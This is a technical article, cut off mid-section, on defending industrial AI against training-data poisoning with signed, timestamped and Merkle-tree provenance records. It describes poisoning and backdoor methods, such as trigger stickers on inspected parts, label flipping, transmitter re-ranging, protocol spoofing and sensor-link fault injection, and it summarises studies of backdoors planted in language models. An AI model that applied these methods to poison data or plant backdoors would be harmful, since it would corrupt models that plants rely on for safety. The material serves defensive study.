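# Data provenance and notarisation as a defence against training-data poisoning in industrial AI

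## How machine data reaches a model, and what a notarised record proves

Data provenance is the recorded origin and handling history of a piece of data. Notarising data means recording a signed, timestamped fingerprint of it, so that anyone can later check whether it has changed. Both matter in industrial AI, where models learn from sensor and machine readings, for example to predict when a bearing will fail, pick out defective castings, or raise an alarm when a water plant behaves oddly. A person who can alter those readings, or the labels attached to them, can alter what the models learn. Training-data poisoning means deliberately changing or adding training data so that a model behaves as an attacker wants.

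A notarised record exposes only some poisoning. It can establish what a device captured, which key signed the data and by what time the data existed, but not that the captured value was true.

### One reading, from the bearing to the training run

For example, the bearing of a pump might be at 71.4 degrees Celsius. The thermometer on it is a thin strip of platinum whose electrical resistance rises with heat, to about 127.6 ohms at this temperature. A transmitter beside it converts the resistance into a current, usually on a scale of 4 to 20 milliamps. If that scale covers 0 to 150 degrees, 71.4 degrees becomes 11.62 milliamps.

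An attacker can interfere before the plant has stored any reading. The crude way is to cool the probe. A subtler way is to change the transmitter's range to 0–174.4 degrees without telling anyone. The bearing stays at 71.4 degrees, but the current falls to 10.55 milliamps, and every computer further along the line receives a reading of 61.4.

The controller, the industrial computer that runs the pump, samples the current and converts it to degrees. This step, called capture, turns a physical signal into a stored digital reading. Someone who can load a new program onto the controller can change the conversion or freeze the value at an earlier reading. Another computer, the gateway, collects readings from plant equipment and passes them to other systems. It reads the controller's values every second or so and adds a sensor name, a unit and a time. Many older industrial protocols have no way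 to check which device is replying, so another machine on the same network can reply in the controller's place. An intruder on the gateway can rewrite everything that passes through it.

Data from wireless sensors passes through more such stops. *Security Approaches for Data Provenance in the Internet of Things* (Faraj, Megías and Garcia-Alfaro, 2024) reviews 40 papers on networks in which a reading hops from node to node before it reaches a base station, often with some processing on the way. Attackers can inject or alter data along that route without anyone noticing. The sensors often have too little energy and computing power for elaborate security, which is one reason there is no single best place to make the first signature.

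The gateway sends the reading to the historian, the database in which a plant stores its past sensor readings and machine states. The reading may stay there for years before anyone uses it to train a model, and during that time anyone with administrator's rights can change 71.4 to 61.4 with one command. A data scientist then exports a data set by querying the historian, averaging some readings, filling a few gaps and saving the file to a shared drive. Anyone who can write to the drive can edit, delete or add rows. A technician, or a script that reads the maintenance log, attaches a label to each training example, giving the answer that goes with it, such as "defective" or "normal". An attacker who controls the labels can poison the data without changing any readings. Finally, anyone with access to the computer that runs the training can point the script at a different file.

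Some changes to the data along this path are legitimate. Many data historians save space by discarding readings that add little to the trend, and the data scientist's one-minute average is calculated from readings, not produced by a sensor. A fingerprint of the reading 71.4 can't be used to check an average that includes it. Either the record must also cover each processing step, or an auditor must be able to repeat the steps from the original readings.

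The path from machine to model is also roughly a loop. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, assumes a typical architecture in which developers keep retraining the model on data from its own operation. An intruder who can influence the plant's readings therefore has some influence over later versions of the model.

### What counts as poisoning

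*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. It sorts these attacks by aim.

An attacker may want to make a model perform so poorly overall that the plant stops using it. The simple method is to scramble training labels, though the attacker may have to scramble a large share of them. Operators can usually see the drop in accuracy in ordinary performance figures, but by then they have already trained the model and perhaps installed it.

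A targeted error is harder to notice because it barely changes overall accuracy. The attacker wants the model to be wrong in only a handful of chosen cases, such as classifying one particular pump as healthy while it wears out.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. An inspection model with a backdoor might reject cracked housings for years but pass any that carry a small yellow sticker. The attacker needs access to both the training data and the housings being inspected, and in a factory the same supplier or employee may well have both.

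Control over labels makes these attacks easier, but an attacker without it can still mount what the taxonomy calls a clean-label attack, which alters only the inputs and leaves an honest person to label them. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples, but they are difficult for any defence that relies on signatures, because the labeller's signature on each label is genuine.

Faulty data and attacks on a finished model both fall outside the definition of data poisoning. A corroded connection can make the pump's thermometer read ten degrees low and harm the model just as sabotage would, but Vassilev and colleagues exclude such unintended flaws from their scope. A notarised record will not distinguish the fault from sabotage, because a reading of 61.4 produces the same hash whatever the motive. Attacks on a finished model include evasion, in which the attacker crafts an input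 that the deployed model gets wrong, and model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers directly with the model's internal numbers. A record of the training data will not reveal either attack, because neither changes that data.

The best-known estimate of how much data an attacker has to change comes from research on language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reported results from training 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 made up 0.00016% of the training text. The backdoor only made the model write gibberish after a trigger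 phrase, and Anthropic left open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The figure does not carry over directly to sensor data, because an attacker can fill a document with any text, whereas a temperature reading is one number that has to look plausible beside the readings around it.

Later experiments support that caution, because the number of poisoned examples needed varies widely. *SilentCall* (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, this time in fine-tuning, a later stage of training, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) is closer to plant data because its examples are rows of network-traffic measurements. With ten poisoned rows among 2,000, one model gave the answer the attacker wanted in 96% of targeted cases, and another did so in 99.7%. Both models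 use their examples as reference material when they run, rather than training on them in the ordinary way, so the result only suggests what could happen in a plant.

Flipping labels in the same experiment did far less. With 5% of the labels wrong, both models stayed above 99% accuracy, and one fell to 88% only when 20% were wrong. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) likewise found that the general quality of a language model worsens with the share of poisoned text. The amount of data an attacker must alter therefore seems to depend on the aim, and a backdoor can take far fewer altered records than a general loss of quality. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that later training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor from a language model. A plant that stores thirty million readings a year needs a check that catches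 a single edit, because even a few dozen altered readings could matter.

### Where an encrypted connection stops helping

Encryption is worth having, but it addresses a different problem from data poisoning. It is still commonly recommended as a defence. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, for instance, lists it among the safeguards, alongside record-keeping and limits on who may modify training data.

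When the gateway sends 71.4 to the historian over an encrypted connection, an eavesdropper cannot read the number, and the usual protocols also let the receiving computer detect any alteration on the way. The historian's server decrypts the message, finds it intact, and writes 71.4 into a table as a plain number. Once the connection closes, no evidence of the intact delivery remains. If an administrator later changes the value to 61.4, the row looks like any other. The export then copies the wrong value into a file, which a second encrypted connection delivers unaltered to the training server.

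Encrypting the disk does not solve this, because the database decrypts a row for any user with permission to read it and encrypts whatever that user writes back. The data needs evidence that stays with it after every connection has closed, and that a person can check without trusting the database or the people who run it.

### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data that changes if any bit of the data changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash whether the input is one reading or a ten-year archive. Notarisation depends on nobody being able to find two different inputs with the same hash.

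A hash alone gives no evidence of origin, since anyone can compute one. If the historian stores each reading next to its hash, an attacker can change 71.4 to 61.4 and replace the hash with a new one that matches. To expose the change, the original hash has to be stored where the attacker can't alter it, or authenticated with a key the attacker doesn't have.

A digital signature is a value made with a secret key that lets others check who approved a piece of data and whether it has changed since. The gateway hashes the reading together with the sensor's name and the time, then signs the hash with its secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can make a valid signature for a changed reading. However, a signature identifies only the key, so an intruder who steals the key or takes over the gateway can also produce valid signatures.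 The plant itself can alter last year's readings and sign them again today.

Trusted timestamps rule out that last possibility. The client sends only a hash to an outside authority, so the data never leaves the plant. The authority adds the current time, signs the hash and time together, and returns the result. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001), the standard for this exchange, describes the timestamp as evidence that data existed before a particular time. A timestamp can also show that a signature was made before its key was stolen.

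A stamp shows that a record existed by the stamped time, but not when the reading was taken. A forger who invents a reading on Tuesday can get a valid stamp for Tuesday but not for Monday. A recording of last summer's temperatures, first submitted today, receives today's date.

### Eight readings in a tree

Signing and timestamping every reading separately would take a lot of resources for a device that produces one every second. A Merkle tree avoids this because it is a tree of hashes whose top value, the root, commits to every item beneath it. One signature and one timestamp on the root therefore cover the whole batch.

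Suppose the gateway has collected eight readings: 70.8, 71.0, 71.1, 71.4, 71.3, 71.6, 71.5 and 71.7. In practice, each entry would also hold the sensor's name, a time and a sequence number. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies one widely known way to build the tree. The gateway first hashes each reading with a zero byte in front, which gives the eight hashes H0 to H7. It then joins each pair of neighbouring hashes, puts a byte with the value one in front, and hashes the result, so H2 and H3 produce H23. It repeats this step until one hash remains. The different first bytes stop an attacker from passing off a joined pair of hashes as a reading.

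```
                          ROOT*
                 /                   \
            H0123*                   H4567
           /      \                 /      \
        H01        H23*          H45        H67
       /   \      /   \         /   \      /   \
      H0   H1    H2   H3*      H4   H5    H6   H7
     70.8 71.0  71.1  71.4    71.3 71.6  71.5  71.7
```

Suppose an attacker changes 71.4 to 61.4. The asterisks mark the hashes that change: H3, then H23 because it is computed from H3, then H0123, then the root. The other eleven hashes stay the same. The new root does not match the one the gateway signed, and the attacker cannot sign the new root without the gateway's key.

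An auditor can check the fourth reading without the other seven, using only that reading, the signed root and three sibling hashes (H2, H01 and H4567). The auditor hashes 71.4 to get H3, joins H2 and H3 to get H23, joins H01 and H23 to get H0123, and joins that to H4567. If the result equals the signed root, 71.4 was the fourth reading in the batch. The same steps starting from 61.4 give a different result.

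Doubling the number of readings adds only one hash to this proof. A sensor that reports every second produces about 31.5 million readings in a year, and checking any one of them takes 25 sibling hashes, or about 800 bytes. A plant could in principle prove one reading to a customer without revealing the rest, but temperatures are easy to guess. The customer could hash every tenth of a degree between 0 and 150 and see which one gives H2. Adding a random number to each entry before hashing prevents that.

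The same structure makes an append-only log possible, a record that accepts new entries but in which nobody can change or remove an old one unnoticed. Suppose the log's operator publishes the root H0123 after the first four readings. After eight readings, the operator publishes the new root and provides the hash H4567. Anyone who kept H0123 can hash it together with H4567 and check whether the result matches the new root. If the operator had changed the reading 71.4 in the meantime, the result would not match.

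Laurie and colleagues designed their log for the certificates that identify websites, but note that the mechanism would suit any kind of binary data. They acknowledge that a log gives the people affected a chance to find bad entries, if somebody looks, but does not keep those entries out. A dishonest operator can also maintain two internally consistent versions and show one to the auditor and the other to the team that trains the model.

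If a log's operator could show different versions to different readers, the remedy is to publish the log's roots where everyone sees the same ones. In *Two-tier blockchain timestamped notarization with incremental security*, Meneghetti, Quintavalle and colleagues describe a system that does this in steps, designed for a client in the financial sector. The client gets a signed receipt from a single computer almost at once, then a second receipt within seconds from a private ledger that several computers keep jointly. Some minutes later, an extra computer combines the recent roots into one and writes it to a public blockchain, a ledger that no single party controls. Their analysis shows that until this last step, a client colluding with all the computers of the private ledger can discard recent blocks and rebuild them with a back-dated document inside. A manufacturer that runs its own log on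 its own servers can always do the same, so its customers have to take the log on trust.

### Five claims about one number

"The data is notarised" can mean several things. A buyer of the data set might want to know all of the following about the reading of 71.4 degrees.

| Claim | What supports it | Where the support gives way |
|---|---|---|
| The data is unchanged | A hash, or a path of hashes up to a signed root | The attacker can replace the stored hash too |
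| It came from this key | A digital signature | A thief has the key, or an intruder controls the device that holds it |
| It existed by this time | A trusted timestamp, or a root in a public log | The time-stamping authority is dishonest or compromised |
| Nothing is missing | Signed sequence numbers | Someone removed readings before the numbering began |
| The value is true | None of these | |

People tend to forget the fourth claim, that the dataset is complete. Hashes and signatures can all be valid on a dataset with readings missing. If someone deletes every high temperature from the week before each bearing failure before building the tree and having the root signed, all the checks succeed, and a model trained on the data learns that bearings fail without warning. To guard against this, the device can number its readings, with each number included in the signed entry. A sequence of 4117,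 4118, 4120 then shows that a reading is missing, but not why, because a network fault leaves the same gap as a deletion.

Numbering does not reveal every missing reading. Cutting readings off the end of a series leaves no gap, so the recipient also needs a signed final count, or at least a known schedule. Numbers assigned by the gateway cannot reveal readings that never reached it. Numbering does also help detect repeated data, because an old reading sent again carries a number already in the log.

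These mechanisms cannot establish the fifth claim, because each takes a string of bits as input and provides evidence only about what happened to those bits afterwards. In the example of the transmitter with the altered range, the bearing is at 71.4 degrees but the controller captures 61.4. The gateway signs 61.4 with its genuine key and the right sequence number, the authority stamps it, and the log accepts it, so the record passes every check an auditor could run on it. The theorems that Meneghetti and colleagues prove about their system establish only that the data existed at a given time and that the client knew it. They write that they are "not concerned with the kind of information" the data carries.

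Signing data closer to the sensor reduces the opportunity to introduce a false value before the first signature and rules out many attackers, but it does not eliminate the risk. Evidence that a value is true has to come from outside the record, such as from a second thermometer or an engineer who knows that a bearing under that load runs hotter. Likewise, a signature on the label "normal" shows whose key approved it, but someone still has to inspect the part to check whether the label is right.

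Vassilev and colleagues recommend records of provenance and integrity as a protection against poisoning. In discussing general degradation, they place these records after sanitisation, in which the developer searches the data for poisoned samples and removes them. If a plant notarises its archive without that search, the record will cover whatever the archive contains, including anything an intruder put there earlier.

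## Signing at capture: a factory gateway and a sensor chip

The earlier a plant signs a reading, the fewer people have had a chance to change it. The gateway is the easiest place to start, because it is an ordinary computer with mains power, memory and a network connection. Researchers have built a chip that signs a measurement inside the sensor, but so far only as a laboratory prototype.

### An agent on the gateway

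Welotec, a German maker of industrial computers, offers gateways that run notarisation software from the Austrian company Tributech. A program called the Tributech Agent collects readings from the plant's equipment over standard industrial protocols. It can subscribe to readings that a device publishes to a message server over MQTT, or request a named value, such as a bearing temperature, from a controller over OPC UA. It also supports ADS, the protocol used by controllers from the German company Beckhoff.

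The agent makes what the companies call cryptographic proofs of the data and stores these proofs in a "blockchain-based security layer". The readings go to the Tributech Node, a server program that stores them, catalogues their sources and checks them against the proofs. Welotec does not give the format of a proof, but a hash of the data would be enough.

The gateway also contains a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that holds secret keys and uses them without releasing them. Welotec says this chip uniquely identifies the gateway and secures the exchange of certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular device. This would make it hard for an attacker to pass off another computer as the gateway. Welotec does not say whether the chip also holds the key used for the agent's proofs. Even if it does, an intruder who controls the gateway's operating system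 can probably make the chip sign false readings, though not extract the key. Tributech also sells an embedded module that equipment makers can build into their machines. According to Infineon's *About Tributech*, the company chose an Infineon security chip as the module's root of trust, the component that all later checks rely on.

Once the agent has made a proof, the node can detect later changes to the reading in the historian, in an exported file or on a shared drive. To keep changed data out of training, the training script must also run the check and reject whatever fails it. Welotec therefore overstates what the design does when its announcement credits the partners with eliminating data sabotage and says that Tributech "prevents" data poisoning. b.telligent, a consultancy that works with Tributech, more accurately promises customers help with "detecting" tampering and poisoning.

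The check can't detect changes made before the proof is created, or a false label that a technician attaches afterwards, unless the label has its own signature. The gateway is also exposed, because Welotec lets customers install and run programs on it remotely through Microsoft's cloud. Someone who steals an administrator's password might install a program that alters readings before the agent hashes them. The gateway's firewall and stripped-down operating system make such a break-in harder, so they probably do more to prevent poisoning than the blockchain does.

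Nobody seems to have published measurements from a plant that uses the system, so a buyer can judge it only by its design. Welotec names no customer and describes joint customer projects as a goal, and b.telligent reports no results either. A fairly simple test would be to alter a known number of readings at each point between the sensor and the training server, then count how many of them the node flags and how often it raises a false alarm.

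### The cable before the signature

The agent first receives a reading at the gateway, although Welotec advertises the data as "auditable from sensor to data consumer". An attacker's options before that point depend partly on the protocol. In the documentation for its data-collection software, Beckhoff lists the security mechanisms of ADS as "none" and advises users to treat the protocol as insecure. An attacker on the plant network could answer an ADS request in the controller's place and report 61.4 degrees. The agent would make a valid proof for 61.4, and the node would confirm it.

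OPC UA can block that attack. It supports passwords, access levels, encryption and certificates for both devices, though Beckhoff notes that the choice depends on what the server supports. With certificates in place, the attacker has to break into the controller. None of this protects the plain electrical signal in the current loop between the thermometer's transmitter and the controller.

Even a short connection can be a weak point. In *Hash-Based Message Authentication Code with a Reverse Fuzzy Extractor for a CMOS Image Sensor* (2025), researchers at Ritsumeikan University in Japan injected electrical faults into the link between an image sensor and its computer whenever a stop sign appeared. The recognition model was 96% accurate on clean images, but it classified all 50 altered images as a speed limit of 60 km/h. The researchers attacked a trained model rather than its training data,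 but the same method would poison a data set if an attacker used it while a factory camera was collecting training images. A gateway further along would then sign the altered images.

### A sensor that signs its own measurements

*In-sensor cryptographic signature generation to link a physical process and an immutable digital entity* (Cardes, Bürgel and colleagues, Nature Electronics, 2026) describes a single chip that contains a voltage sensor, a unit that hashes the sensor's output and a unit that signs the hash. The digital measurement reaches the hashing unit without crossing an exposed wire, so an attacker cannot easily replace it before it is hashed.

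The sensor produces a stream of one million bits a second, in which the proportion of ones follows the voltage. The hashing unit combines 10.24 seconds of this stream with the hash of the previous block and a flag showing whether the device has restarted, and produces one SHA-256 hash. The signing unit then makes a signature in less than half a second. Software outside the chip uploads the signature to a public repository, while the owner keeps the recording private until someone asks for proof.

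The signature covers the raw bitstream, which software has to filter to produce a readable voltage curve. A person who receives only the curve can't check it against the signature. They also need the original 10.24 million bits and the details of the filter.

The chip can also show that a recording was made after a certain time, which an ordinary timestamp cannot do. Before each recording, the software loads the newest hash from a public blockchain into the chip, which includes it in the first block. Nobody could have known that hash earlier, so the recording must have been made after the hash appeared. The upload then sets the latest possible time. In the team's test, the chip recorded two blocks of electrical signals from heart-muscle cells in a dish, and these two limits placed the recording between 14:34 and 14:40 on 6 August 2021.

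A gateway could include the same public value in its hashes, but the evidence would be weaker because an intruder could feed the gateway an old file and have it hashed today. On the combined chip, the intruder would have to replay the old signal as a physical voltage.

Cardes and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype is not secure enough to use. The chip cannot generate its own secret keys, so they know the keys and could sign manipulated data. It uses RSA signatures with 1,024-bit keys, a length that US government guidance retired for signing more than a decade ago. It also lacks a counter that survives a loss of power, so someone could make three recordings, switching the chip off between them, and discard the second without detection.

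It is hard to judge whether a factory sensor has enough power and space for such a circuit. The main article gives no power figure and no separate area for the signing unit, which took up a comparatively large part of the chip. The whole chip measures 3 by 3.8 millimetres, and the team made it with a 180-nanometre process, which is old and makes digital circuits large. The team's calculations suggest that a chip made with a modern process could sign 60 blocks of high-speed video a second without excessive power or area, but the prototype handles only a single voltage channel.

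The Ritsumeikan researchers estimated that an authentication circuit for a two-megapixel camera sensor would take up about 67,000 gate equivalents, a unit equal to the area of one simple logic gate, or 0.86 square millimetres in a process of the same 180-nanometre generation. That is about a thirteenth of the area of the Cardes chip, but the comparison is skewed in the camera circuit's favour because the Cardes figure covers a whole working chip, including its sensor. The camera circuit's area comes from design software, and the researchers have yet to build the circuit into a sensor.

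The camera circuit also has the easier task of computing a message authentication code, a short tag that the camera and the receiving computer each calculate with the same secret key. If the tags match, nobody without the key has altered the image on the way. But the computer can also make a valid tag for a false image, so a customer who distrusts the plant can't rely on the tag. Tags could still protect the link between camera and gateway, and the gateway could add a signature that outsiders can check.

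Hash functions designed for tiny devices would have taken up more space on the chip than the general-purpose function BLAKE2s. They are slow and the image data arrives quickly, so some would have needed more than a hundred copies running in parallel, while a single copy of BLAKE2s could keep up. About a third of the final circuit does the hashing, and most of the rest derives the secret key from tiny manufacturing differences between pixels.

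Signing inside the sensor does not help if the signal reaching it is false. IOB's *As deepfakes rise, a chip could bring back trust* (2026), an announcement from one of the institutes behind the Cardes chip, says there is "no opportunity to tamper with the data before it is secured". That is roughly right for digital data, but Cardes and colleagues themselves mention that an attacker could place a screen in front of a signing camera. Hayashi, Asano and colleagues note more generally in *Signature for Objects* that a signature on data taken from an object does not rule out tampering with the object. Cardes and colleagues suggest combining signed data from different types of sensor, so that an attacker has to fake all of them consistently.

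The technology is still some way from factory use. The team has applied for a patent, but Swissinfo reports that ETH Zurich, where much of the work took place, expects further steps before commercial use. DW's *How camera sensors and AI could help detect deepfakes* (July 2026) described a camera sensor that a Basel team was still developing. For the next few years, most plants that want signed data will have to sign it at a gateway.

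### What batching costs

A plant with 1,000 sensors, each producing one reading a second, collects 86.4 million readings a day. If the gateway uses ML-DSA-65, one version of a US standard for signatures meant to resist quantum computers, each signature takes 3,309 bytes. The gateway can sign every reading, or put the readings into a Merkle tree and sign only the root.

| One signature for | Signatures a day | Storage for signatures a day | Path from a reading to the root | Longest wait for a signature |
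|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reading | 86.4 million | 286 gigabytes | None | Almost none |
| Each second of readings | 86,400 | 286 megabytes | 10 hashes, 320 bytes | 1 second |
| Each minute of readings | 1,440 | 4.8 megabytes | 16 hashes, 512 bytes | 1 minute |

A reading with its timestamp might take 16 bytes, so a thousand readings a second would produce 1.4 gigabytes of data a day. If each reading were signed individually, the signatures would take up about 200 times as much space as the readings. A typical security chip would also be too slow, because it takes roughly a tenth of a second to make each signature.

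The size of quantum-resistant signatures is a large part of the problem. Elliptic-curve signatures, a common older type, take only 64 bytes each, so signing every reading with them would add 5.5 gigabytes a day, which a plant might accept. Signing every reading with ML-DSA-65 instead would take about 50 times as much storage.

To let a customer check a single reading from a batch, the plant has to send the signature and the 16 hashes, 3,821 bytes in all, compared with 3,309 for a reading with its own signature. Batching saves data when someone checks many readings at once, as a training team would. The team can rebuild each minute's tree from its 60,000 readings and compare the root with the signed one, without individual proofs. The plant doesn't have to store the proofs either, as long as it keeps the readings. Storing every proof in advance would take 44 gigabytes a day.

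Signing readings in batches causes a delay. With one root a minute, a reading waits half a minute on average for its signature, and an intruder on the gateway can change it during that time. If the gateway crashes, up to 60,000 readings may lose their place in a signed batch. The plant can still use them, but it should mark them as unsigned instead of signing them later. A minute's delay hardly matters for a model that will train on the data next month, but it matters a lot for an alarm that has to react within seconds, so a plant that wants to authenticate live readings needs shorter batches or message authentication codes.

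In *MultiChain Blockchain Data Provenance for Deterministic Stream Processing with Kafka Streams*, Ramaki and Schintke (2026) tried batching on live data from two Berlin weather stations. Their program groups readings into fixed windows, two hours long in their examples, and builds a Merkle tree for each window. A private blockchain stores the root, the number of readings, the start and end times and the location of the data file, but not the readings themselves.

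Much of their work went into making the result repeatable, and two separate computers produced identical roots. The program assigns each reading to a window by its timestamp, because a network delay could otherwise push the reading into the next window and change that window's average. It also writes every reading in one fixed format, since an extra space or a different order of fields would change the hash and look like tampering.

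The stored number of readings can expose a duplicate reading that leaves the root unchanged. When a level of the tree has an odd number of hashes, the program pairs the last one with itself. If C's hash comes last in the sorting order, a batch of readings A, B and C therefore has the same root as A, B, C and C. An attacker who repeated C would change the count from three to four.

With its default settings, the blockchain handled at most about 2.1 entries a second, and adding more computers to submit entries did not raise that limit. This is enough for about 126 gateways if each submits one root a minute, but a single plant would need 1,000 entries a second to record every reading separately.

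### Blockchain or signed log

A blockchain is most useful when several organisations need a common record and none of them will let another run it. Suppose a foundry, a machining company and a car maker all add data about the same brake castings. If a batch of brakes fails, each company has a reason to alter its own records. On a shared ledger, a company would need many others to cooperate before it could remove an entry, and no single operator could block a new one.

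IOTA, which offers notarisation on a public ledger, argues that central authorities are expensive and can become single points of failure. In its blog post *Flexible, Tamper-Proof Records on IOTA*, it also accepts that central systems are essential for a company's internal work, and recommends the ledger for sharing data between organisations. This distinction matters here because much industrial training data never leaves the company that produced it.

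A signed append-only log with outside witnesses may be enough for a single plant and its customers. The plant runs the log. Each witness, perhaps a customer, an insurer or a certification body, keeps the latest root it has seen. When the plant publishes a new root, the witness checks that the new tree contains the old one unchanged and then signs the new root, all without seeing any readings.

Suppose there are five witnesses, and customers accept a root only if at least three have signed it. To show two customers different histories, the plant would need six signatures, three for each version. At least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. Customers therefore have to trust that the plant can't corrupt even one witness. If they require four signatures instead, at least three witnesses would have to sign both versions, so the plant would have to corrupt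 all three. But the log would then stop if two witnesses went offline.

The idea of notarising data without a blockchain dates back to at least 2021, when Buccafurri, De Angelis and Lax published *Data Notarization without Blockchain*. Codenotary, a software security company, sells record-keeping built on append-only logs. In a press release about its patent, it lists the provenance of AI data sets among the uses.

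A private blockchain can seem more independent than it is. If one manufacturer runs all the computers that maintain it, the manufacturer can rewrite its history, just as it could with a log on its own servers. Welotec does not specify in its description who runs the blockchain behind the Tributech system, so buyers should ask. If the plant or a single supplier runs it, a witnessed log would probably be simpler and give stronger evidence.

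### Stolen keys, new devices and old machines

If a gateway stores its signing key in a file, an intruder can copy the key and keep signing false readings after the plant has cleaned the gateway. A security chip limits the damage because the intruder can use the key only while controlling the gateway, but signatures made during that time still pass every check.

A stolen key does not invalidate older records whose roots had already reached an outside log, but it is hard to know when the theft happened. Suppose a plant finds an intruder on its gateway, and its last clean inspection was six weeks earlier. At 86.4 million readings a day, about 3.6 billion readings now have signatures that prove very little. The plant should publish a notice in the log that it no longer accepts the key, and keep those six weeks out of training unless another source confirms the readings. A saboteur could therefore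 deprive the plant of six weeks of usable training data merely by leaking a key.

Replacing a device gives attackers another opening. When a gateway is replaced, the plant has to record that a new key now signs data from the same pumps, and an attacker who can make that entry doesn't need to steal the old key. If the old gateway still works, it can sign the new gateway's key before being retired. If it has failed, two people could approve the replacement and enter it in the log. The plant also has to keep the old public key for as long as it keeps the data, or nobody will be able to check the old signatures.

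Welotec's management software can create, distribute and withdraw certificates for all of a customer's gateways. This makes gateways easier to replace, but an intruder who gained access to the software might introduce a false gateway at any site. The camera circuit from Ritsumeikan ties its key to the physical sensor, so the receiving computer has to record a new fingerprint whenever someone changes the camera. The prototype chip from Cardes and colleagues does not yet have a verifiable link between a published key and a particular piece of hardware.

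Much of the equipment in an old plant can't sign data, and a company won't scrap a working press to get equipment that can. It can instead put a small signing gateway in the same locked cabinet as the controller, so that the unsigned data travels over a metre of cable inside the cabinet instead of a network across the site. For a few critical measurements, it can also split the sensor's electrical signal and send it to a second, independent recorder. If someone reprograms the controller to report 61.4 degrees when the sensor measures 71.4, the second recorder will still show 71.4.

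Each record should state where the data was first signed. A data scientist can learn much more from "signed at the gateway, received over ADS" than from "notarised". A team could then accept readings signed at the gateway for routine models and require better evidence for a model that controls a safety function.

### Signatures that have to last for decades

Manufacturers of aircraft parts or power-station equipment may need their records for 30 years or more, and a plant may keep training new models on its old archive. Signature methods don't always stay secure that long. A sufficiently large quantum computer could derive the private keys for RSA and elliptic-curve signatures from the public keys. A forger could then alter readings from 2026 and sign them with the plant's real key.

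ML-DSA relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To forge a signature, an attacker would have to solve a hard problem about short distances in such a grid. ML-DSA's grids have extra mathematical structure, which keeps signatures reasonably small but might also give an attacker something to exploit.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published ML-DSA as a standard in August 2024, after several years of public review. Such a review can't prove that no weaknesses remain. A much faster way to solve the lattice problem would weaken the signatures or break them.

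Staying with RSA or elliptic curves would be no safer, because a quantum algorithm for breaking them is already known and needs only a large enough quantum computer. A plant can reasonably sign with ML-DSA today, but it should not assume that the signature will still be convincing on its own in 2056.

Timestamp renewal keeps evidence usable after the method that produced it is broken. Suppose a plant signs a root in 2026 and gets it timestamped. In 2038, experts warn that the signature method is weakening, so the plant hashes the old root, signature, timestamp and certificates together and gets the hash timestamped with a stronger method. If someone breaks the old method in 2045, they can forge a signature with a 2026 date, but they can't get the 2038 timestamp that the genuine record has. The plant repeats the process whenever the newest method starts to look weak.

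Renewing old evidence takes little work while the hash function remains sound. At one root a minute, 20 years of data produce about 10.5 million roots. The plant can put all the old evidence into one more Merkle tree and renew it with a single timestamp. If the hash function is weakening, the plant has to rehash the original readings with a new one. That means processing about 630 billion readings, or 10 terabytes at 16 bytes each, which is manageable only if the plant has kept them.

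The renewal must happen before anyone can break the old method. After that, a forged record can look identical to a genuine one, and a new timestamp can't show that either dates from 2026. An attacker who breaks a method may keep it secret, so a plant can't know how much time it has left. Cardes and colleagues argue that future quantum computers will not compromise recordings signed before the method was broken. That is true only if the repository's dates remain trustworthy, and they acknowledge that a more durable blockchain would have to replace the one they used for testing.

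Hash-based signatures don't use lattices. In the simplest version, the signer creates two random secret numbers for each bit of the message's hash and publishes the hashes of all these numbers. To sign, the signer reveals the first number of each pair if the corresponding bit is zero and the second if it is one. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare the results with the published hashes. A forger would have to reverse the hash function to find the unrevealed numbers.

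Such a key is safe for only one message, because a second signature would reveal more of the secret numbers. Practical schemes therefore combine a huge number of these keys under a Merkle tree, whose root serves as the public key. SLH-DSA, which the US standardised in 2024, works roughly this way, and the signer does not need to track which keys it has used. Its security depends on a hash function, which a notarised record already relies on, so adding the signature does not require assuming that some other mathematical problem is hard to solve.

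SLH-DSA signatures are large and slow to make. At a security level comparable to ML-DSA-65, the compact version's signatures are 16,224 bytes each, about five times the size of ML-DSA-65's. Signing every reading would produce 1.4 terabytes of signatures a day, which is unworkable. SLH-DSA would also be demanding for a small sensor. MIT News' *New chip can protect wireless biomedical devices from quantum attacks* reports that quantum-resistant cryptography in general can increase power consumption by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

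At one root a minute, however, SLH-DSA signatures take up only 23 megabytes a day, and a gateway has plenty of time to make each one. A cautious operator could sign every root with both SLH-DSA and ML-DSA and accept a batch for training only if both signatures are valid, so a forger would have to break both methods. Together, the signatures would take up about 28 megabytes a day.

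## Signing data sets and labels: Microsoft's VAMP and a vehicle-sound experiment

A gateway can sign every reading it collects, but a model rarely trains on the raw readings. Data scientists average them, throw some away, combine them with other data and attach labels. Each of these routine steps produces a file that the gateway's signature doesn't cover.

### Why the first signature stops matching

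Suppose a plant has a year of signed temperature readings and wants to train a model on them to predict bearing failures. The data scientist first resamples the data by replacing each batch of eight readings with its average, but the average does not match the root that the gateway signed.

Next the data scientist filters out the hours when the pump was switched off. The remaining data may all be genuine, but nobody can tell from the signatures why the other hours are missing. An attacker can delete the hours when the pump ran hot before each failure and pass the deletion off as part of the filter.

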